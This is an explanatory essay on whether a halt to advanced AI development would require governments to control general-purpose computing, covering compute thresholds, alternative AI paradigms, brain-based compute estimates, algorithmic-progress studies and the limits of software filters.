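# Governing general-purpose computing to block AI progress: the powers a halt would need and the risks of those powers

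## What is the argument that blocking AI means governing all computers?

Some researchers, politicians and campaigners want governments to halt the development of more capable artificial intelligence, either for some years or permanently. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks, which they expect nobody will be able to control. Critics of a permanent halt argue that many kinds of computing might lead to capable AI, so stopping them all would require controlling computers in general, in every country. They add that whoever held that control could use it for many other purposes. Technologists were already arguing about this in 2000, and the dispute revived in 2025 and 2026, when several groups published plans for a halt or a long slowdown.

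### The basic terms

A general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Laptops, phones and the servers in a data centre are all general-purpose computers, and they differ mostly in speed and memory.

Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses or a machine has available. Engineers usually count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. An AI chip is a processor built for AI calculations and used mainly in data centres. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 (a thousand trillion) FLOP per second on AI work and costs about $40,000, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

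Training creates an AI model from data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Rules on AI often apply only above a certain amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. The policy proposal *Keep the Future Human* would have American companies register every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10^26. A single H100 chip working at full speed would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need just under four months, and a laptop that manages a trillion FLOP per second would need about three million years. A laptop can therefore train a leading model only in principle, and the dispute is about how long that will remain true.

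Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute, could narrow it. If, for illustration, better methods halved the compute needed each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over three years and about 10^23 in ten. A new paradigm, meaning a different basic approach from today's training of large neural networks, would be a larger change. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, attributes recent progress to better hardware, more efficient use of algorithms and data, rising investment, and new training paradigms. Chip controls act directly on hardware but affect new ideas only indirectly, because researchers need computers to test those ideas.

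Treaties, coalitions and world governments are also distinct. A treaty binds the states that sign it, and each normally enforces it at home. A coalition is a group of states that acts together and may pressure outsiders, for instance by refusing to sell them equipment. A world government is a body that can make rules for every state and enforce them, whatever it is called.

### The five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

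1. Many different methods can produce capable AI.
2. What the methods share is the need for computation.
3. Banning one method or one kind of chip therefore moves the work elsewhere, so a lasting block must cover computation in general.
4. Covering computation everywhere needs an authority that can see and stop what any computer does, in every country.
5. That authority can use the power for other ends.

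The critics need step 1 to mean that at least one alternative to today's neural networks can run on hardware outside the controls. If every alternative also required a warehouse full of AI chips, controls on those chips would catch them all, however much the methods varied. A participant in the online discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that such an alternative is likely to turn up, because sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than the leading developers use have been rare. That is a reasonable point about any given year, but a small annual chance adds up. If the chance of such a discovery were 2 percent a year (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), it would be about 18 percent over a decade and 64 percent over fifty years.

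Almost nobody disputes step 2. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief on how states could check one another's AI work, treats compute as one of the most promising places to look because advanced AI cannot do without it. Governments could track the movement of AI hardware, or manufacturers could change their chip designs. Supporters of a halt welcome this dependence because it gives regulators something physical to count, while critics see it as the source of the problem because nearly everything else in a modern economy depends on computation too.

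Step 3 depends on that overlap. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. With computers, the forbidden work and the permitted work can run on the same machine. But moving banned work to other machines may be slow and expensive. Alexander argues that ordinary chips are a very poor substitute for AI chips, because hundreds of small processors working together lose much of their nominal power to delays and memory limits. If that is right, a ban on AI chips could hold back development for a considerable time before anyone had to consider restricting laptops. Step 3 is therefore much more likely to hold over fifty years than over five.

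Step 4 makes two demands, and a regime might meet one without the other. The authority must be able to tell forbidden computing from permitted computing, and it must reach every country, since a single state outside the rules could host the work. Both demands are matters of degree. Counting the AI chips in registered buildings reveals far less than reading what each chip is doing, and a treaty among the few states that can make such chips falls well short of a world government. The argument's alarming conclusion follows only if these weaker measures fail.

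Step 5 is a claim about opportunity, so its defenders need only show that a later holder of the power could use it to do harm, even if the people who set up the controls mean none. The two dangers they have in mind are function creep, in which a power spreads to purposes other than the one it was created for, and lock-in, in which a political order becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it from within.

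None of the five steps concerns how dangerous AI is. A person could accept all five and still want the halt because they think superintelligence would be worse than the authority needed to prevent it.

### Stopping AI for good, or delaying it

How many of these steps a critic needs depends on what the halt is meant to do. The strong version of the argument opposes a plan to stop AI indefinitely, by any method, and it needs all five. If step 1 is wrong, governments would only have to control the hardware for the one method that works. If step 3 is wrong, a ban on AI chips would be enough. If step 4 is wrong, something lighter than universal supervision would work, and if step 5 is wrong, the universal authority would be burdensome but not dangerous.

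The weak version is aimed at a plan to delay today's method for some years. It doesn't need steps 1 and 3, because a government that only wants a delay can ignore any rival method that would take longer than the delay to mature. It keeps step 2 and reduced forms of steps 4 and 5: an authority over chip factories and large data centres, in the countries that have them, and the question of what else that authority might do. Such a regime would not govern all computers, so a critic of the delay has to argue instead that power over large data centres is dangerous by itself, or that governments would keep extending the delay until it became permanent.

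The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The weak version of the argument applies to this plan because it is a delay. A ban that lasts until someone can show that superintelligence is safe is harder to classify because it has no end date. If the proof never comes, the strong version applies.

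### From Joy and Kurzweil to the halt proposals

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the question to a wide audience with his April 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, above all because their products might copy themselves, and he thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. After considering defensive shields and escape into space, he settled on "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the later treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

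Joy wrote that nuclear technology had divided fairly cleanly into military and commercial uses, and that radioactivity was easy to measure. The new technologies did not divide that way. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Enforcement would therefore need a regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering cyberspace as well as physical sites, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. These points contain much of steps 3 and 4, but Joy thought verification was difficult rather than unsolvable and favoured going ahead.

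The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise + Peril*. He shared many of Joy's fears but disagreed about how much technology to give up, which he called the granularity of relinquishment. He argued that nanotechnology had no single programme to close, because it came from a general trend toward smaller devices that many separate projects were pursuing for different reasons. Giving up the whole field, he believed, would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He was willing to accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can reproduce in the natural environment, as well as oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. In his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he said that stopping these technologies was not feasible without a totalitarian system. The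 philosopher Max More (2000), in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, had already called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignorance of earlier thinking about future technologies.

The investor Peter Thiel combined Kurzweil's two objections at a 2007 conference on machine intelligence, in an interview that the magazine Reason published as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. Thiel said that if only the virtuous gave up the technologies, the wicked would develop them, and that the only way to prevent this would be "a totalitarian world-state". At the time he was backing the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has since drafted an international agreement to halt AI development.

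In the early 2010s, people on internet forums about AI risk discussed the idea of "global technological stasis". Some thought a ban on AI research was hopeless because the work needed only a few computers and dangerous code was hard to recognise. They asked whether it would be easier to hold back all computing. Others answered that this was at least as hard, because any country that slowed its computing would fall behind the rest unless something like a world government held every country to the same pace. A few objected that a large enough alliance could slow computing by controlling the chip factories. The discussion was speculation about a distant problem, and no government was considering such a plan.

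By 2026 the proposals had become concrete and had reached establishment figures. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, because no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty (Browne 2026).

### Who presses the argument now, and who rejects it

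Peter Thiel still makes this argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports his claim that worldwide treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums would build the institutions a future tyrant needs. Lichtenberg observes that this tyrant looks like "everyone who would constrain his portfolio", which is a fair reason to be wary of Thiel's claim but does not refute any of the argument's five steps. A critic of Plan A, in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* (2026), contends that if the whole economy comes to run on AI, physical access to all AI computing lets governments watch practically everything. Other critics fear that whoever ran a system for controlling the world's compute could make their own rule permanent.

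On the other side, Alexander argues that Plan A's rules for chip factories and data centres resemble existing American rules for addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without producing a surveillance state. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt, address the question "How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?" on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "By acting soon", while only a few companies make the necessary chips and a single Dutch firm, ASML, sells key machinery for making them. They do not expect every state to join willingly, and they call for a treaty with real monitoring and enforcement.

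Alexander and Thiel are partly arguing about different things. The comparison with medicines fits a ten-year delay enforced through chip factories and data centres, whereas Thiel's world-state applies to an indefinite ban on whole technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to connecting the two, because they say the present bottleneck in chip production "is not permanent".

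## How many routes to capable AI are there, and do they all need enormous computers?

Step 1 of the argument, that many different methods can produce capable AI, is true in the sense that engineers have several working choices for a model's design, the way it learns and the hardware it uses. But critics of a halt need at least one combination that works on computers outside the controls, and nobody has publicly shown such a system. The human brain is the main reason to think one is possible, though the history of AI research gives the strongest grounds for doubting that one is near.

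### Model designs

Almost every leading AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. The usual design is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer compares each word in a passage with the words before it, so doubling the length of the passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Recurrent networks read one word at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size, so the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A recurrent design from 1997 called the LSTM led language modelling until the transformer displaced it. State-space models, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known, use the same idea in a mathematical form that modern chips can process quickly during training. The original Mamba models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, which is small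 by current standards, and a fixed-size summary makes it hard to recall exact details from a long text. Developers have therefore started combining these designs with transformers. Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba all released hybrids in 2025 that keep some transformer-style comparison and replace the rest with recurrent or state-space layers, which need less computation. The hybrids compete with good open models, and their makers train them in the same data centres as other models.

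A mixture of experts changes the transformer in another way. It divides much of the network into many parts and sends each word through only a few of them, so a very large model does a modest amount of arithmetic per word. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this design in DeepSeek-V3, a frontier model with 671 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the model's final training run took 2.79 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the chip time, but a single chip would still have needed 318 years to complete that run. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at large scale.

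### Learning methods

Developers train nearly all of these models by gradient descent. They measure the error in the model's output, calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect it, adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeat. In the first stage of training a language model, this error is called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means the model predicts text better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

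In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward when they work. Leading developers now use it as a second stage, to teach a pretrained model to write code or solve scientific problems. It can also train a system from scratch. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without learning from human games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the practice games, but the finished network was small enough to run on a home computer. This difference between the computing power needed to train a system and to run it is important to the argument about the brain.

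Evolution strategies train a model without calculating gradients. The developer makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores them, and shifts the parameters toward the copies that did best. The method works well on large numbers of ordinary processors because they need to exchange very little data. In 2017, OpenAI used 1,440 processor cores to teach a simulated human figure to walk in ten minutes. In 2025, researchers applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of parameters, but mainly to adjust models that gradient descent had already trained.

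Program search looks for an explicit piece of code rather than producing a large set of parameters. The search is hard because ten choices at each step give 10^20 possible twenty-step programs, almost all of them useless. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) narrows the search by having a large language model suggest promising changes to a program, then keeping or discarding each change based on an automatic test. It has found useful new algorithms, but it is hardly an independent route because it depends on a leading language model.

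### Hardware

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games and later adapted for AI. Google trains its Gemini models on a different chip of its own design, so developers can reach the frontier without Nvidia's products. Any reasonable definition of an AI chip would cover both kinds.

Ordinary processors can do the same calculations, but much more slowly. People run small language models on laptops and phones, and many of them are surprisingly good, but nobody trains a leading model on those devices.

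The American company Cerebras makes wafer-scale chips, each made from an entire silicon wafer and about the size of a dinner plate. Other manufacturers cut a wafer into dozens of chips. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, so this hardware is useful at the frontier, at least for running models. Wafer-scale chips come from the same kind of advanced factory as GPUs and run in the same kind of data center.

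Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely, with artificial neurons that stay idle until a signal arrives and with memory placed next to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, contains 1,152 such chips and 128 billion artificial synapses (the connections between neurons), roughly a thousandth of the number in a human brain. Optical processors do part of the arithmetic with light. In 2025, the company Lightmatter demonstrated one that ran established image and language networks almost as accurately as electronic chips. Nobody has used either technology to train a model near the frontier. If either matured, a law that defined AI chips by reference to GPUs would need rewriting, but somebody would still have to manufacture the new chips in quantity, and inspectors could look for the factories.

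The hardware that should worry supporters of a halt is therefore ordinary processors and the GPUs already in people's gaming computers. They are so widespread that no regulator could collect them. The threat they pose to a halt depends on whether a better method could make them sufficient for capable AI.

### The argument from the brain

The human brain suggests that capable AI could run without an enormous computer. The brain uses about 20 watts and supports every intellectual task that humans perform. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, built on this observation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimated a 75 percent probability that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, the best consumer graphics card of the time, could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to invent new science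 and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

Byrnes treats the brain's own computation as an upper limit on what such a system would need. To estimate that limit, he starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and each carries a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, so the full range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. An H100 performs about 10^15, so matching the top of the range in arithmetic alone would take about a hundred H100s, which would cost about $4 million at the price given earlier.

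Byrnes argues for the lower part of this range. He thinks 10^14 is the better count of synapses and 1 FLOP per signal is enough, which brings the total to about 10^14 FLOP per second at most. An RTX 4090 comes close to that, at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. He expects a further reduction, perhaps a hundredfold, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a silicon chip, without simulating individual neurons. He compares this to a laptop multiplying two numbers, which is vastly faster when done directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes acknowledges that he offers no justification for the hundredfold figure.

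Memory is the other constraint. Byrnes estimates that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge that language models also hold, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, he notes that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would give about the same total, and that rate seems to him, if anything, too high. An RTX 4090 can read its memory at 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second.

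In 2024 Byrnes raised his memory limit to about 100 gigabytes, or roughly a trillion bits, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary recall, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He stands by his headline probabilities. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and each read through it at the card's full speed would take a tenth of a second. Byrnes may still be right, since he thinks most memories lie dormant at any moment, but the card no longer has a comfortable margin.

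Other objections concern how well chips suit brain-like computation. A graphics card (GPU) reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse and mostly inactive. One critic calculated that a card would sit idle waiting for data most of the time, and that a brain-sized model would need about a hundred cards. Another assumed that every synapse needs its own place in memory and arrived at nearly a thousand data-centre chips. Byrnes also cites the researcher Jacob Cannell's estimate of about 1,000 GPUs for training. Byrnes replies to all of these that future programmers need not copy the brain neuron by neuron. Nobody can settle this without knowing how the brain's method works.

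When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was much higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second (about 3,600 gaming cards or 300 H100s), for an AI that only had to meet a weaker standard. The spread between these estimates matters less than it seems for the politics of a halt, because even 1,000 GPUs is a small installation by 2026 standards, and a regime that watched only the largest data centres would miss it. Controlling single gaming cards would raise a different problem, because people keep them at home.

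### Running it, training it and finding it

All these figures are for the computing power needed to run a finished system. Byrnes assumes that people have known how to build one for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient. Creating the first such system could take far more computing power than running it, as it did for AlphaZero.

Byrnes also argues that training a brain takes little activity relative to the work it can then do. Raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of twenty takes about twenty times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. An extrapolation from language models, which he attributes to the analyst Holden Karnofsky, gives a ratio of several hundred million between training and a year's work. If AI came to resemble brains in this respect, training would take relatively little computation too. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP per second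 is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the rescinded US executive order.

Two years later, Byrnes (2025) went further in *Foom & Doom 1*, guessing that something like one consumer gaming card will be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, possibly within a couple of weeks. The earlier figures alone do not bring the training time on one card down to two weeks. At 10^14 FLOP per second, twenty years of a brain's activity would keep an RTX 4090 busy for more than twenty years. Byrnes's hundredfold saving would cut this to about three months. A two-week run would need several such cards or a still larger saving, so the scenario depends heavily on the size of the saving, which he has not defended in detail.

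In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that today's language models lack. His evidence is that the cortex appears to be a fairly uniform learning system, repeated about a hundred million times with small variations, and that its design must fit in a small genome. The same brain that evolved on the savannah also later invented farming and rockets. In his view, language model developers are making up for the missing core with enormous amounts of compute and labour. Once somebody finds it, he expects that getting from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. By then, he thinks, tens of thousands of people and groups would be able to train such a system, and knowing the location of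 every giant data centre would help governments only marginally.

If this view were correct, critics of a halt would have everything they need from step 1 of the argument. But Byrnes says that very few researchers share it, and he estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead fairly smoothly to superintelligence. His estimate of 30 person-years covers only the final stage of the work, after the new method has shown signs of promise. The earlier work is the hard part, and he concedes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars studying the cortex without working out its method. He guesses, with little confidence, that such AI will arrive in roughly 5 to 25 years.

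Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that progress would be slower than Byrnes expects. Developers would probably have weak, inefficient versions of a new method before a good one, and could combine those versions with existing language models. If so, governments would get some warning, and the first dangerous system would run on a large computer even if its successors did not. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise great profits, though he offers a few exceptions, including nuclear chain reactions and wheels on suitcases.

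Byrnes expects humans to make the discovery, using language models as ordinary research tools. That prediction looks less safe than it did. In 2025 he cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, which makes it easier to imagine an AI discovering a new paradigm. The month before, AI also found faster algorithms for problems that computer scientists had long thought settled, though the gains were tiny. For one of them, 3SUM, the running time fell from n^2 to n^1.9992, a saving of under 2 percent on a billion items. But AI capable of such research currently runs in data centres, so a halt that restricted data centres would slow this kind of search as well.

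Byrnes thinks that even if training stayed expensive, trained models would eventually leak, and people could then run and modify them at home. This is a serious objection to a regime that lets a few licensed companies train powerful models. It has less force against a successful halt, because no one would have trained such models.

### Most measured progress has depended on scale

The history of language models gives some evidence of how far better methods can reduce the need for large computers. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied hundreds of published models and concluded that the training compute needed to reach a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If researchers could achieve another improvement of that size on any computer, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 5 × 10^21, which a single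 H100 could finish in two months.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) examined this estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asking whether each innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They define the gain from a new method as a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a certain performance, the new one needs C divided by f(C). When f(C) is always 2, the innovation halves the compute that a student and a technology company each need. When f(C) grows with C, the company saves a larger proportion than the student because it uses more compute.

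The second case occurs when two methods improve at different rates as compute increases. Researchers usually find that the reducible part of the loss (the part that better training can remove) falls as a power of compute. If this part is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one, then the new method can match the old method's loss at compute C with f(C) = k·C^(1−α/β) times less compute, where k is a constant. If β is even slightly larger than α, this gain keeps growing as compute increases.

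Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models. They first removed modern refinements from a transformer one at a time, including improved ways of marking each word's position. Most refinements saved less than half the compute, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, predicted a combined improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement at this small scale was 7.9 times. The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. The savings from refinements made after 2017 hardly grew in this way.

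Another large gain came from correcting how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. Early guidance, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured large models trained on too little data, until DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected it in 2022. The mistake had little effect on small training runs but wasted a great deal of compute in large ones.

When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to 2023 compute budgets, the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold gain and the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain. These two innovations, which depend on scale, made up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain from all the innovations they considered, calculated on logarithms because the gains multiply. This is the primary source for the claim, common in arguments over Plan A, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. An earlier version of the study,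 which MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises, put the share that does not depend on scale at under 10 percent.

The figure is a share of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct. The older estimate was 22,000-fold, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The two innovations account for about 72 percent of that larger gain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the team had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude to get its results for 2023. When the team raised or lowered the key measurement by a quarter, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. But the study covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became central to the leading models.

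Later work partly fills that gap. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers that find mixtures of experts cut the compute needed at large scale by a factor of 7 or even 20. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant factor of 2. The larger savings would raise the share of progress that depends on scale. Forethought is more cautious about reinforcement learning. Small models seem to benefit less from it than large ones, but no one has measured the relationship cleanly. Estimates that cover recent years, some of which include training after pretraining, suggest much faster progress overall. They range from sixfold a year in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* to between 16-fold and 60-fold in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

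This is encouraging for a halt, because it implies that a ceiling on compute would also hold back much of the progress in methods. Forethought calculates from the earlier version of the MIT study that a developer limited to 10^18 FLOP would have seen efficiency improve 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, compared with 21,400-fold for developers with growing compute budgets. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer. Conversely, Plan A would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow the discovery of better methods, and Forethought thinks the extra compute would make such methods easier to notice.

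Byrnes draws a different lesson from the same evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. A small public project called nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, for about $73, compared with an original cost of some $43,000. Byrnes attributes the 600-fold difference to cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning methods (5 times), engineering of the training process (2.5 times) and better data (8 times). He infers that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given paradigm allows. A new paradigm might then become efficient almost as soon as it worked, as his basement scenario requires.

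I think both readings of the history are consistent with the numbers, because the numbers describe improvements to one family of models.

 They cannot tell anyone how a paradigm that does not yet exist would behave on a small computer.

### How much compute the research itself needs

Inventing a method and exploiting it can require very different amounts of computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each one. About half could have been developed under a limit of either eight H100s or the compute used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed negligible computation, although some of those required many chips for testing. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.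 He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, so this conclusion does not suit his side.

The transformer, the most telling entry in the catalogue, took little computing to invent. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in all their published experiments and trained each model on a single machine with eight GPUs. One H100 at full speed could repeat all of those experiments in about eleven hours. The transformer accounts for most of the progress measured at MIT, although its greatest benefits went to people with enormous computers.

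Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing research needs. They come from published papers, which leave out failed experiments, and they often omit later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. The computing needed is also rising, by about two and a half times a year for the innovations that required substantial calculation. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. However, researchers under a strict limit would find ways to use less computing, and might turn to methods suited to small machines.

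In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out runaway improvement through software alone. Because this is an assumption, their forecast is not separate evidence that progress depends on compute. Kaplan, who can see the work inside a leading company, reports that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for research, and a training run just below 10^26 FLOP still needs a large data centre.

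So far no low-compute approach has competed with language models. Anyone who found one could save billions of dollars, so the lack of one is some evidence that capable AI needs a lot of computing power. The evidence would be stronger if investors had funded many alternatives generously, but most of the money and talent has gone into language models, and a new approach attracts little of either until it can do something that language models cannot.

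Researchers have shown that many routes to useful AI work and that several can reach or approach the frontier, but not that any route needs little computing power from beginning to end. The brain makes such a route plausible, perhaps even likely given enough time, but nobody knows how to build it or when somebody will. That uncertainty is a much bigger problem for a permanent ban than for a ten-year delay.

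## Can a computer be built that runs everything except AI?

According to step 2 of the argument, every route to capable AI needs computation. Video games, weather forecasts and payrolls need it too, so a halt would be much easier to enforce if manufacturers could build computers that ran everything except AI. Nobody knows how to build a computer that reliably recognises and rejects AI programs. Manufacturers can build computers that are too slow or too isolated to train a leading model, and the practical dispute is about how severe those limits would have to be and how long they would last.

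### The arithmetic of AI

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices means computing a large batch of weighted sums. To compute each sum, the chip multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and almost as many additions, or about 2 billion FLOP.

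Video games also use matrix multiplication. To show a scene from a new angle, the computer multiplies the position of every point by a small matrix, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions per point. Engineers who simulate a bridge divide it into small pieces and solve the equations that connect them, using matrices that can have millions of rows. No one can tell from a single multiplication which of these jobs it belongs to.

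Games, engineering and AI all use matrices, but of different kinds. Games use many tiny ones. Engineering matrices consist mostly of zeros, and the calculations often need high precision. AI uses large, dense matrices and can work with approximate values, so AI chips have special circuits for multiplying such matrices at low precision. Nvidia has also put these circuits in its gaming cards since 2018, because games now use small neural networks to sharpen the picture. Phones use similar circuits for photography and speech recognition. Phones and gaming computers that couldn't run AI would lose these features, which is why proposals for a halt concentrate on the training of powerful models.

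Training is also hard to tell apart from inference because both consist mainly of matrix multiplications. Running a typical language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each word, while training it takes about 6, since the chip must also calculate how to adjust the parameters. The clearest mark of a frontier training run is its size, with thousands of chips exchanging data constantly for weeks or months.

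### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits what any filter for programs can do. Under the theorem, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has a particular behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. "Behaviour" here means what a program computes, however its code is written.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A perfect test for programs that train an AI would provide such a method, so it cannot exist. A regulator with the test could take a harmless program that searches for the solution to some equation and attach an AI training program that starts only if the search finishes. The combined program would train an AI exactly when the search ends, so testing it would reveal whether the search ever ends.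 The same procedure would work for any other program put in the search's place.

The theorem rules out only a test that is always right about every possible program, though people sometimes cite results like this as proof that controls on software are hopeless. Antivirus software works fairly well despite this limit. A regulator could also accept a test that caught every AI program but blocked many programs that weren't AI.

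Other rules avoid the theorem because they don't depend on what a program computes. A computer can check a program against an approved list without analyzing what it does. It can also count operations and stop at a limit, or slow down all the data leaving a chip. These rules are imprecise, since a cap on operations limits climate models as well as language models, and an approved list excludes any program its keepers haven't yet examined.

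### Doctorow's wheel and car

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, argued that lawmakers keep misjudging computers because they see programs as features that can be removed. That assumption is sensible for most complicated products, which can usually lose a feature and remain useful. If a legislature bans hands-free phones in cars, the cars are still cars. Doctorow thinks a computer is much more like a wheel. Nobody would ask for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, because a wheel is too simple and too general to have a feature worth removing.

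Doctorow applied this to "appliances", computers meant to do one job, such as playing music or games. Their makers build a complete computer, rather than a simpler machine, and add software that stops the owner from installing other programs, seeing which programs are running or stopping them. He called the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it". His examples included 6 million Sony music CDs that secretly installed software that hid itself and watched for attempts to read the songs.

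He also described how one restriction leads to another. A film company that encrypts its films has to hide the key from the customer's own computer. It then has to stop people who find the key from sharing it or explaining how they found it. By 1996 governments had agreed on a copyright treaty that led to laws against all of this, but copying kept getting easier.

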